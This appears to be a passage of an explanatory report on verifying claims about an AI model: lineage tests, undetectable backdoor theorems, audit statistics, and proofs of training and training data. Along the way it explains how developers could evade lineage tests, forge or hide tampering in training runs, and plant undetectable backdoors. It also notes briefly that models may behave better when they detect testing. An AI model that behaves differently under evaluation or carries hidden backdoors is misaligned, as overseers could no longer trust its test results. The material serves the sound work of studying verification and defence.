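| Part of the code | What a reader can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The model's size and structure | What its weights encode |
| Training objective | What training rewards | What the model learned from the data |
| Filters | Where the system blocks or rewrites text | What a trained filter will miss |
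| Tool permissions | Which actions the model can request | Which ones it will choose |
| Routing | Which model receives each request | How that model replies |

The architecture helps check the compute claim. A standard language model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, has roughly 12 × 80 × 8,192², or 64 billion, weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a small piece of text). To reach the published 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need about 26 trillion tokens. If the settings specify 13 trillion, either the settings or the published figure is wrong.

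Code is also good evidence about routing. A rule that sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model would contradict the claim that only M answers customers. Tool permissions can set firm limits. If the surrounding software gives M no tool for sending email, M can't send any, whatever its weights contain. That limit disappears if one of the permitted tools can run any program and has an internet connection.

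A reader can learn much less from the code about whether M will help someone build a biological weapon. The same training program can produce a model from cookery books or from virology papers, and the two files of weights would have the same size and format. The program that runs the model would multiply and add the numbers in either file in the same order. The code may include a filter for dangerous requests, which can make the service behave very differently from the model alone. But if the filter is itself a trained model, its code has the same limitation.

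## What can be learned from the weights, or from behaviour without them?

M's source code reveals little about what M has learned. If the developer also shares the weights, the verifier can run the model on any input, record every intermediate number and compare the weights with those of other models. But nobody can read tens of billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, and some of the obstacles are mathematical, so better tools won't remove them. Most outsiders never receive the weights and can study only M's replies.

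### Tests of lineage

The developer claims to have trained M from scratch on D. If M is an adapted copy of another company's model, a verifier who has both models' weights can usually tell by comparing them.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began from independent random weights. Their method uses a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that feed into the next layer, and their order is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps units 3 and 7 along with their connections, the model's outputs stay the same. Training starts from random weights, which makes every order equally likely, and ordinary training methods treat all the units alike. The basic test works as follows:

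1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model, keeping each unit's connections, and measure the similarity again.
3. Do this for 99 different shuffles.
4. See where the original score ranks among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original order is no different from a shuffled one, so its score has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. Ranking first therefore gives a p-value of 0.01. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, meaning that someone trained the original further, unit 3 in the copy still resembles unit 3 in the original, and shuffling destroys the resemblance.

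A hundred scores can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version of the test, which pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The pairing is random for unrelated models, but for related models it mostly matches each unit with its own counterpart. With only 10 units, a random pairing has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of matching every unit correctly, and the chance is even smaller in real layers, which have many more units.

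The group tried its tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. For the Llama 2 fine-tunes listed in the paper, the faster tests gave p-values too small to store as a standard 64-bit number.

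A dishonest developer can defeat these tests by shuffling the copied model's hidden units, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test, which compares two sets of internal signals that any shuffle must rearrange in the same way. It still detected a copy after they retrained individual layers from scratch. However, its false-positive rate has no mathematical guarantee. Its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. This is reassuring, but it does not cover every way of disguising a model.

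Even a perfect result can't distinguish a parent model from a sibling, since two fine-tunes of one ancestor are also related. The tests also classify a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's outputs, as independent of the model it imitates. If the developer distilled M from a competitor's model, M would pass as easily as an honestly trained model. A pass is therefore almost no evidence against distillation (the likelihood ratio is about 1), though it is very strong evidence against careless copying.

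A similarity score also needs a comparison group. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied having derived its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, people argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their tool prints the range for unrelated pairs next to every score. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes, and on a small benchmark it found the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates. It can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which averages the weights of several others. In one case its estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions.

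### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to sell approvals. The key shows how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

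Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example to introduce their theorems in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Their most general theorem covers testers who can only send queries. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which are called one-way functions. If they exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored counterpart. No efficient tester can detect the backdoor through queries, or find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. A tester who also had the weights might notice the added machinery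 but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

For testers who hold the weights, the proofs cover much narrower classes of model:

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature models (one hidden layer of random cosine units) | Certain lattice problems, also used in post-quantum cryptography, are hard |
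| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard |
| Weights and unlimited computing power | Some deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None |

The last row comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The construction requires a first layer that compresses its input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows where some of them are. The backdoored and honest weights have nearly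 the same probability distribution, so inspecting them hardly helps, however much computing power the inspector has.

None of the results for testers with weights applies to M if it was trained the way language models normally are. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction that applies to language models, but it is far from practical and requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. They also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor: someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. So it remains open whether an ordinary large model could hide a backdoor from everyone who holds its weights. The theorem about queries is more relevant to M's service, because the filter that screens dangerous requests may be a classifier.

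Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors can't have this kind of protection if they enter only through the labels of poisoned training examples, though the defender needs the weights and enough examples of the trigger.

In the hidden-layer constructions, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A verifier who checked the training by rerunning it with the trainer's own random numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

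Another response is to remove backdoors without looking for them, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random u, run the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then run it again to add the two results. If the errors are independent, all three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so a majority vote over many repeats is almost always right. The random u also stops an attacker from choosing which inputs the program sees in the first two calls. The paper proves that similar methods work when the correct answers follow certain simple patterns, such as a nearly linear function, but replies to customers' questions have no such known structure.

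### Proving a property of the weights

A verifier with the weights could also try to prove that M never behaves in a certain way. For a small network, it might try to prove that the output stays below a given value whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties like this is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the verifier knew which ReLUs were passing numbers on, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and the check would be easy. But each ReLU can be in either state, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations, which is about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

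NP-completeness means that a violation, once found, can be confirmed quickly by running the network on the input that causes it. No known method always finds a violation, or rules one out, in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This limit applies to the worst case, and many particular networks are easier to check. The *Reluplex* solver considers both states of a ReLU only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it on prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. These networks were about ten times larger than those earlier tools could handle.

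Progress since then has been limited. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. It cautiously cites the nine-year-old ACAS Xu result as a sign of the technique's potential for real-world networks. A full proof about a model of M's size is still far out of reach.

More computing power would not make the property easier to state. The solver needs constraints on numbers, and "M will not help anyone build a biological weapon" is not one. Somebody would have to define, in terms of token sequences, every request and reply that counts as help. If that definition were poor, a valid proof could still fail to rule out the danger.

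Interpretability researchers look for understandable structure in a model's internal calculations, which doesn't require a complete specification. A discovery can be strong evidence. If an inspector finds a mechanism that switches off M's refusals when a certain phrase appears, others can confirm it by trying the phrase. Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a method detects 30% of hidden mechanisms and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. An alarm then favours a hidden mechanism by a likelihood ratio of 6 (0.30/0.05), but a clean result favours a clean model by only about 1.36 (0.95/0.70). Nobody knows the real rates for large models, which helps explain why the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods inadequate for verification. An efficient interpretability method is also an efficient test, so the backdoor theorems imply that it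 can't reliably detect the backdoors they cover.

### Lineage without the weights

If the developer keeps M's weights private, a verifier can still look for signs of M's ancestry in its replies. The simplest method is to send M and a suspected parent the same prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. But unrelated models often match too, because developers train them on similar text.

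*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) therefore compares the suspected parent with a group of unrelated control models. Suppose M agrees with the suspected parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 35%. If we treat the two counts as independent, the difference is more than four standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. In tests on over 600 models, the largest with 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the pairs the method flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs.

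The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of two independently trained models than to those of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2. A tester with poor controls could therefore accuse the wrong developer or miss a real copy.

A model can also have several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, build a list of likely ancestors by repeatedly moving the candidate most similar to the model onto the list, until the remaining candidates look equally distant from the model. With 2 true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. The guarantee that the list includes every ancestor holds in the limit of many prompts.

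A developer who suspects that M is a copy of its own model can test this if it kept a record of the order in which it used its training data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the owner's training examples and check whether later examples score higher. If the owner shuffled the data before training, the order is unrelated to an independent model's probabilities, so the test gives exact p-values whatever the data contained. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of open models, the p-values were around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test works best when the service reveals token probabilities, though the owner can estimate them from repeated replies.

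Evasion is a problem for most of these methods. Nikolić and colleagues do not study deliberate evasion, and *Stemma* (2026), another query-based test, assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect the test prompts. These tests are better at finding careless copying than at catching a developer who expects them.

### The rule of three

For claims about behaviour, the obvious approach is to test M many times and count the failures. Suppose a verifier sends 10,000 requests and M handles all of them safely. As with the random checks on records, the chance of a clean run of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the share of requests on which M fails. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

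(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

Under that 0.03% bound, a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The verifier would need about 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

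The tests must also be independent. If the verifier writes 100 prompts and makes 100 trivial variations of each, the 10,000 results may provide little more information than 100 tests, which would give a bound of 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir's lineage tool had no false positives in 107 comparisons. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 2.8%, but many of those comparisons involved the same models, so the true limit is probably higher. The bound also doubles if the graders notice only half of M's failures.

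Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose one customer request in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A random sample of 10,000 customer requests has about a 99% chance of containing no such attempts, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from a clean result about how M handles them. The verifier can write 10,000 weapons requests instead, but the bound then applies only to requests like the ones the verifier thought of.

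Attackers choose their requests deliberately. If 0.03% of the ways to phrase a forbidden request get past M's safeguards, an attacker who tries 10,000 independent phrasings has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. A failure rate that would be excellent for ordinary mistakes can therefore offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. Backdoors are worse, because their owner needs only one attempt and the inputs that trigger them can be so rare that random testing has almost no chance of finding one.

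Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will underestimate its failure rate in ordinary use.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries, largely because of what they can do with the weights. They can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the reply, which makes the search for failures much more efficient than guessing. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, and fine-tune a copy to find out whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability. If M refuses to discuss virology but answers expertly after an hour of further training, it probably had the knowledge already, and someone who stole the weights could bring it out in the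 same way.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, takes a more favourable view of queries. It describes query access as "minimally necessary" for an informative audit and argues that queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Queries work for any kind of model and are easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because the operator can change the system after the audit or treat the auditor's requests differently.

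The disagreement is smaller than it looks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also discusses when auditors need stronger access, and auditors can detect some failures without the weights. By the rule of three, if M gives customers wrong dosages in answer to 1% of ordinary medical questions, 300 well-chosen queries have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error, provided the graders recognise it. The case for weight access is much stronger for rare failures that an attacker might look for, although an auditor who has the weights still can't rule out every failure.

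Queries test the whole service, including its filters, its standing instructions and whichever model is answering at the time. An auditor who studies only a model's weights needs separate evidence that customers are using that model.

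## Can an outsider check how a model was trained?

Neither M's weights nor its replies show how the developer trained it. An inspector still had to trust the statement in M's provenance record that code c and data d produced checkpoint k. Running the training again would test this claim, but that would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it.

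Most of these methods need a training transcript, which is a record of the code, the order of the data, the random seeds and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that governments make developers keep one for every large training run. An inspector could use a true transcript to work out how much compute the run took, what was in the data and which training methods the developer used. Because a dishonest developer would write a false transcript, Shavit wants inspectors to confirm that retraining from the transcript would produce the weights they found on the developer's chips, and that no other valid transcript would.

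### Rerunning parts of a run

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to test transcripts. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data it used between them. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, reruns each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint at the end, allowing for small rounding differences.

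The scheme is useful only if forging a convincing series of checkpoints takes at least as much computation as training. Later papers showed that a forger can exploit the tolerance to do it with less.

Recent experiments show how loose the tolerance can get. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, built a system for scientists to verify each other's training runs. The verifier reruns a segment and calculates:

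error = (distance between the rerun's final weights and the claimed ones) ÷ (distance the rerun moved the weights)

A segment scores 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the scientist never ran it and submitted the same checkpoint as its start and end. The verifier sets the tolerance by rerunning segments of its own training run and multiplying the largest error by ten. For small image classifiers, whose calculations did not repeat exactly on the GPU, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the claimed weights can be wrong by most of the distance training should have moved them and still pass. In one test, a scientist stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment. The segment scored 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65, so the fabricated run passed.

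The method did catch large-scale cheating. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network, with up to about 500,000 weights each. When a cheat had corrupted the data or the weight updates throughout training, every such run failed. When a cheat had skipped a share s of the training, the chance that 10 random segments would all be genuine was at most about (1 − s)^10:

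| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted maximum share that pass | Measured share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

By the same formula, checking 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs that were 10% fabricated. But 10 draws would have caught a cheat who tampered with only one segment 1.5–12% of the time.

The team also tried to detect cheating from training statistics alone, such as the size of the weight updates. This failed against cheats who copied statistics from a genuine stretch of training. Given a fabricated run and an honest one, the detectors rated the fabricated run more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A forger can copy training curves too, so the curves in a developer's published report are weak evidence.

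The verifier must keep its choice of segments secret until the scientist has committed to the whole run. It must also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the released model. Without this check, a dishonest scientist could submit genuine segments from one run alongside a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues leave the check for a full implementation.

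Verification took 1.5–2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, mainly because the verifier has to train a complete model of its own for comparison. Rerunning the 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier could rerun segments of a much larger model, but no ordinary verifier could train a second copy of it just to set the tolerance.

### Replaying a run exactly

If honest reruns matched bit for bit, the verifier would not have to allow for small differences, and forgers could not exploit that allowance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model trained so that reruns do match. They work for Gensyn, which is developing a network that pools other people's computers for machine learning. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors (the gradient),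 then updates the weights. Gensyn released software that lets anyone replay any of Open-1B's 80,957 steps on one machine and check whether the result matches exactly.

Standard training software has a deterministic mode, but it only makes results repeat on the same hardware. Gensyn needed bit-for-bit identical results from NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, so its library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on all of them. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps avoids this by calculating the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, however many processors share the work.

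The replay must also use the same text in the same order. Most training software distributes the data differently when the number of chips changes. Gensyn used the seed and the list of data files to define one long sequence of text passages before dividing the passages among the chips. An auditor with a single machine can therefore reconstruct the batch that 48 chips shared.

Those chips have to combine their gradients at every step, and the order matters too. Ordinary communication software chooses an order that suits the network, but Gensyn uses a fixed order. With four servers, for example, the cluster always calculates (g1 + g2) + (g3 + g4) rather than ((g1 + g2) + g3) + g4. The auditor's machine calculates the four gradients one after another and adds them in the same pairs.

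The cluster hashed its data, weights, gradients and optimiser state (the running averages that guide each update) at every step. These hashes let an auditor check any step of the run, not just the final model.

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens over 29.5 days, using six servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the cluster repeated some steps, and the team compared the new hashes with those from before the interruption. This was a useful test of whether the training is repeatable, although it took place on Gensyn's own cluster.

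Supporting exact replay slowed training. On the same six servers, an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard training library, ran 5.2 times as fast. That comparison leaves out the hashing, which added about 6 seconds to every step. With hashing on, as in the real run, the PyTorch version was about 6.7 times as fast. Gensyn had already reduced the slowdown by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the model's predictions were somewhat worse than those of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained with the same recipe. If M's training slowed down fivefold, it would take 10,000 chips nearly five months instead of 29 days.

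Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that outsiders can check machine-learning work, and its RepOps library is proprietary. If the library contained a mistake or a hidden change, it could affect the original run and every replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match. A second library, written independently to the same rules, would remove most of this worry, much as a second compiler does in Wheeler's test.

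Exact replay is also possible without RepOps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), describes a method in which the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results and records some of the rounding decisions. A verifier with different hardware can then get the same results.

### How many steps to replay

One H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of Open-1B and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, at the speed Gensyn measured on a single server. Most outsiders will therefore replay only a sample. If the trainer had altered 1% of the steps, 300 random replays would miss them all about 5% of the time, by the same formula as for replicas. If only one step had been altered, 300 replays would have a 0.4% chance of finding it. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 76,900 replays, nearly the whole run.

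A trainer can confine the evidence of tampering to one step. Suppose it secretly adds poisoned text at step 40,000 and follows the published recipe from then on. Replaying step 40,000 will give weights that differ from the published ones, but replaying any later step will give an exact match, because the replay starts from the already altered weights.

A small alteration can matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, attackers may need only a few examples to plant a backdoor. The effect of a single poisoned batch might fade as training continues, so an attacker may prefer to spread the examples out. Even then, if the attacker altered 100 steps, an auditor would need to replay about 2,400 randomly chosen steps for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered step.

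Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and the weights in between can't be recovered from their hashes. An auditor who wants to test step 40,050 has to rerun training from the checkpoint for step 40,000. This makes a single random check take about 50 times as much computation on average, though the auditor can also check the hashes of all the steps along the way.

Gensyn proposes dividing the work among volunteers. If 1,000 volunteers each checked a different 81 steps, they would cover the whole run. Anyone relying on the combined result would have to trust the volunteer who checked the altered step, or ask several volunteers to check every step.

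Exact replay also requires access to the data, the training code and the checkpoints. Gensyn published all three, but M's developer refuses to share even the final weights. The developer might let inspectors replay steps inside a secure building, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

### Settling a dispute between two trainers

Replaying every step catches even a single alteration, but it takes as much computation as the training. Refereed delegation lets a verifier with an ordinary computer use someone else's full replay. The best-known version for machine learning is Verde, which Arasu Arun and colleagues published in 2025.

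Suppose a customer pays two companies to train the same model from the same code and data. If their final hashes match, the customer accepts the model. If they differ, a referee finds out who is wrong:

1. The referee asks both companies for the hash of their training state halfway through the run.
2. If the two hashes match, the referee searches the second half. If they differ, it searches the first half.
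3. The referee keeps halving the search until it finds a step where the companies agree on the state before it but not after it. For 80,957 steps, this takes at most 17 rounds.
4. The referee searches the operations inside that step in the same way. If there are 10,000 of them, this takes at most 14 more rounds.
5. The companies now agree on the inputs to one operation and disagree about its output. The referee does that operation itself.

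The disputed operation might be one large matrix multiplication, a tiny part of the training run. Allen and colleagues note that Verde's referee must still hold the whole program and be able to carry out operations of this size. That is too much for a program on a blockchain, which other schemes use as their referee, but reasonable for a regulator with a server.

The referee reaches the right answer if at least one company is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and nobody calls the referee. The method also needs honest runs to match bit for bit, which Verde achieves with RepOps.

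A system called TAO keeps the chips' normal arithmetic and gives each operation its own tolerance. The tolerances come from theoretical limits on rounding error and from tests on different hardware. The halving search then looks for an operation where the disagreement exceeds its tolerance. This gives a cheat much less room than a single tolerance for a whole segment of training, but deviations within the tolerances can still pass.

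A second trainer for M would be hard to find. It would need D, C and enough chips to repeat a run of 10^25 FLOP, and most outsiders have none of these. A rival government might have the chips, but M's developer would be especially reluctant to give it the data. Refereed delegation makes most sense for smaller jobs, where paying for the training twice costs less than being cheated.

### Proving training without revealing it

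With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer would publish commitments to the data and the weights and prove that the declared training procedure produces those weights from that data. Sanjam Garg and colleagues formulated the idea in 2023 and measured which parts of training take the most computation to prove. A later system, Kaizen, improved the way proofs of many steps are combined into one. Combining them spares the verifier of a long run from checking a separate proof for every step.

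Existing systems are still far from M's scale. zkDL proves the training of image networks with tens of millions of weights. VeriLoRA handles a language model with 13 billion weights, but it only proves fine-tuning of a small add-on to the model, and each step takes about 250 seconds to prove. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training roughly 500,000 times as expensive.

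These proof systems also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, whereas AI chips round their results. Developers of earlier systems therefore converted the model to a simpler number format, so their proofs covered a slightly different calculation from the one the chips normally do.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could avoid both problems. They propose the following procedure:

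1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Devices on the network separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. After the developer has committed to these hashes, an auditor chooses a step and some random positions within its calculations.
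4. The developer reruns the step from saved weights. It then proves that the numbers at those positions match the hashes and follow from one another under the chip's real rounding rules.

The network devices are meant to stop the developer from inventing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. In the strongest version, the auditor owns the devices.

Checking matrix multiplications takes most of the computation. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut that works with exact arithmetic. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This avoids multiplying the two matrices, and a wrong C almost always fails. With rounded arithmetic, a correct C can also fail, because the two sides round in different places.

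Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead check 4,605 random entries of C. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.01% are wrong, that chance rises to 63%. They estimate that proving a step takes about 100,000 times less computation with sampling than with checking every entry, and they consider sampling essential at this scale.

### What the team measured and what it projects

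The team estimates that its design would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights. It expects that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Only part of this rests on measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% slower, rising with the length of the text | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
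| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% slower | Projected, assuming faster software than the team's test version |
| Proving one full training step | About 7 hours on 1,024 chips, at a cost of $14,000 | Projected from assumed proving speeds |
| All the audits in one run | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Projected |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

Making training repeatable slows it by only a few per cent here, whereas Gensyn's repeatable training took several times as long. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need results to repeat only on the developer's own type of chip, while Gensyn needed them to match on everyone's. The proof therefore has to account for how the developer's chip rounds numbers, and no such proof exists yet.

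The measurements also leave out a common way of training large models, which splits each layer across the chips in a server. For the large messages these chips exchange, the repeatable settings the team tested cut communication bandwidth by 64–89%. The team thinks custom software could fix this and that the effect on total training time would be small, but it has not shown either.

The paper lists 13 open problems:

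| Area | What researchers still need |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking rounded matrix multiplications; a cheaper proof of each multiplication; a working proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients |
| Repeatable training | A repeatable version of the attention calculation with less than 5% overhead; a standard way to describe how each type of chip rounds |
| Independent observation | An open-hardware network monitor that works at full speed; a way to match network traffic to the model's numbers; a monitor for traffic inside a server; a way to tell hardware errors from tampering |
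| Wider coverage | Support for mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the committed specification |

The proof of backpropagation is the biggest risk. Nobody has produced one for a full language model using the arithmetic that chips actually use. The team's first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. The team acknowledges that failure could mean redesigning the whole system, so 36 months looks optimistic. Even if the proof succeeds, the design won't cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 until researchers extend it.

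Hardware errors are a problem for every method that relies on exact results. Chips occasionally miscalculate without warning, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to studies. Training a model like Llama 3.1 takes about 10 million chip-hours, so an honest run could contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A verifier that treats every mismatch as cheating could fail an honest developer, but one that excuses a few hundred mismatches lets a dishonest developer hide a deliberate change among them. A developer could run every step twice to find its own errors, but that would double the cost of training.

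Small changes could also go undetected under the audit budget. It would allow 10,610 checks on a run of 100,000 steps, and only 10 of these would cover a whole step. Even if every check went to a different step, they would reach only about 11% of the steps, and most would test a single operation. Larger lies are much easier to catch. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it had declared, about half of the steps would contain undeclared text, and seven random checks of the training inputs would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

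## Can a developer prove what data was used, and what was not?

Random checks will probably expose a developer that secretly doubles its training data, but most disputes over training data concern much less, often a single book. Suppose a novelist suspects that the developer trained M on her latest novel. Three different claims could be at issue:

1. Inclusion: M's training data contained the novel.
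2. Exclusion: M's training data did not contain the novel.
3. Closed list: M's training data contained nothing outside dataset D.

The novelist wants to prove inclusion, probably against the developer's wishes. The developer may want to prove exclusion to her and the closed list to a regulator. A developer may also want to prove inclusion, for example if a rule requires it to train on examples of safe behaviour.

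The easiest claim to prove is that particular data was used, because one piece of evidence can be enough. For example, the model might reproduce several pages of a novel, or the developer might let an inspector rerun the training step that used it.

Proving that data was not used is harder because the claim covers every step of training. An inspector who reruns 1,000 steps without finding the novel has not checked the remaining steps, and M may have trained on the novel without being able to reproduce it. But the inspector knows what to look for, and can search D for sentences from the novel or prompt M to continue its chapters.

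Proving that the list is closed is harder still, because it means proving an exclusion claim for every text outside D, including texts the inspector has never heard of. If the list is closed and D lacks the novel, then M did not train on the novel, but proving that M did not train on that one text does not show that the list is closed.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a protocol for checking a developer's whole account of its data. The developer gives the verifier its dataset and training transcript, and has to trust the verifier to keep them secret. The protocol borrows from proof-of-learning but has to stop a more determined forger, because a developer hiding illegal data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more on a false account of it.

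Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset. It then hashes those hashes together with a random number it chooses, which produces a seed that fixes M's random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later deletes the novel from its list, the seed and the order of the remaining data change, so the saved checkpoints will no longer match the list.

The seed also blocks two known tricks. The developer can't choose starting weights that are already close to the finished model. It also can't design artificial data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the whole dataset before it knows what the weights will be at each step.

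The verifier then needs to check that the checkpoints fit the declared order. Language models are slightly better at predicting text they have just trained on than similar text they have not, and Choi and colleagues measure the difference for an item d at a checkpoint W:

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Memorisation of a stretch of data usually peaks at the first checkpoint saved after the model trains on it, then fades. The verifier therefore measures how much the memorisation of each item rises from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer has lied about which data was used between two checkpoints, the rise for each claimed item has only a 50% chance of exceeding the median rise across the dataset. Out of 100 such items, 65 or more would exceed the median only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence for the declared order.

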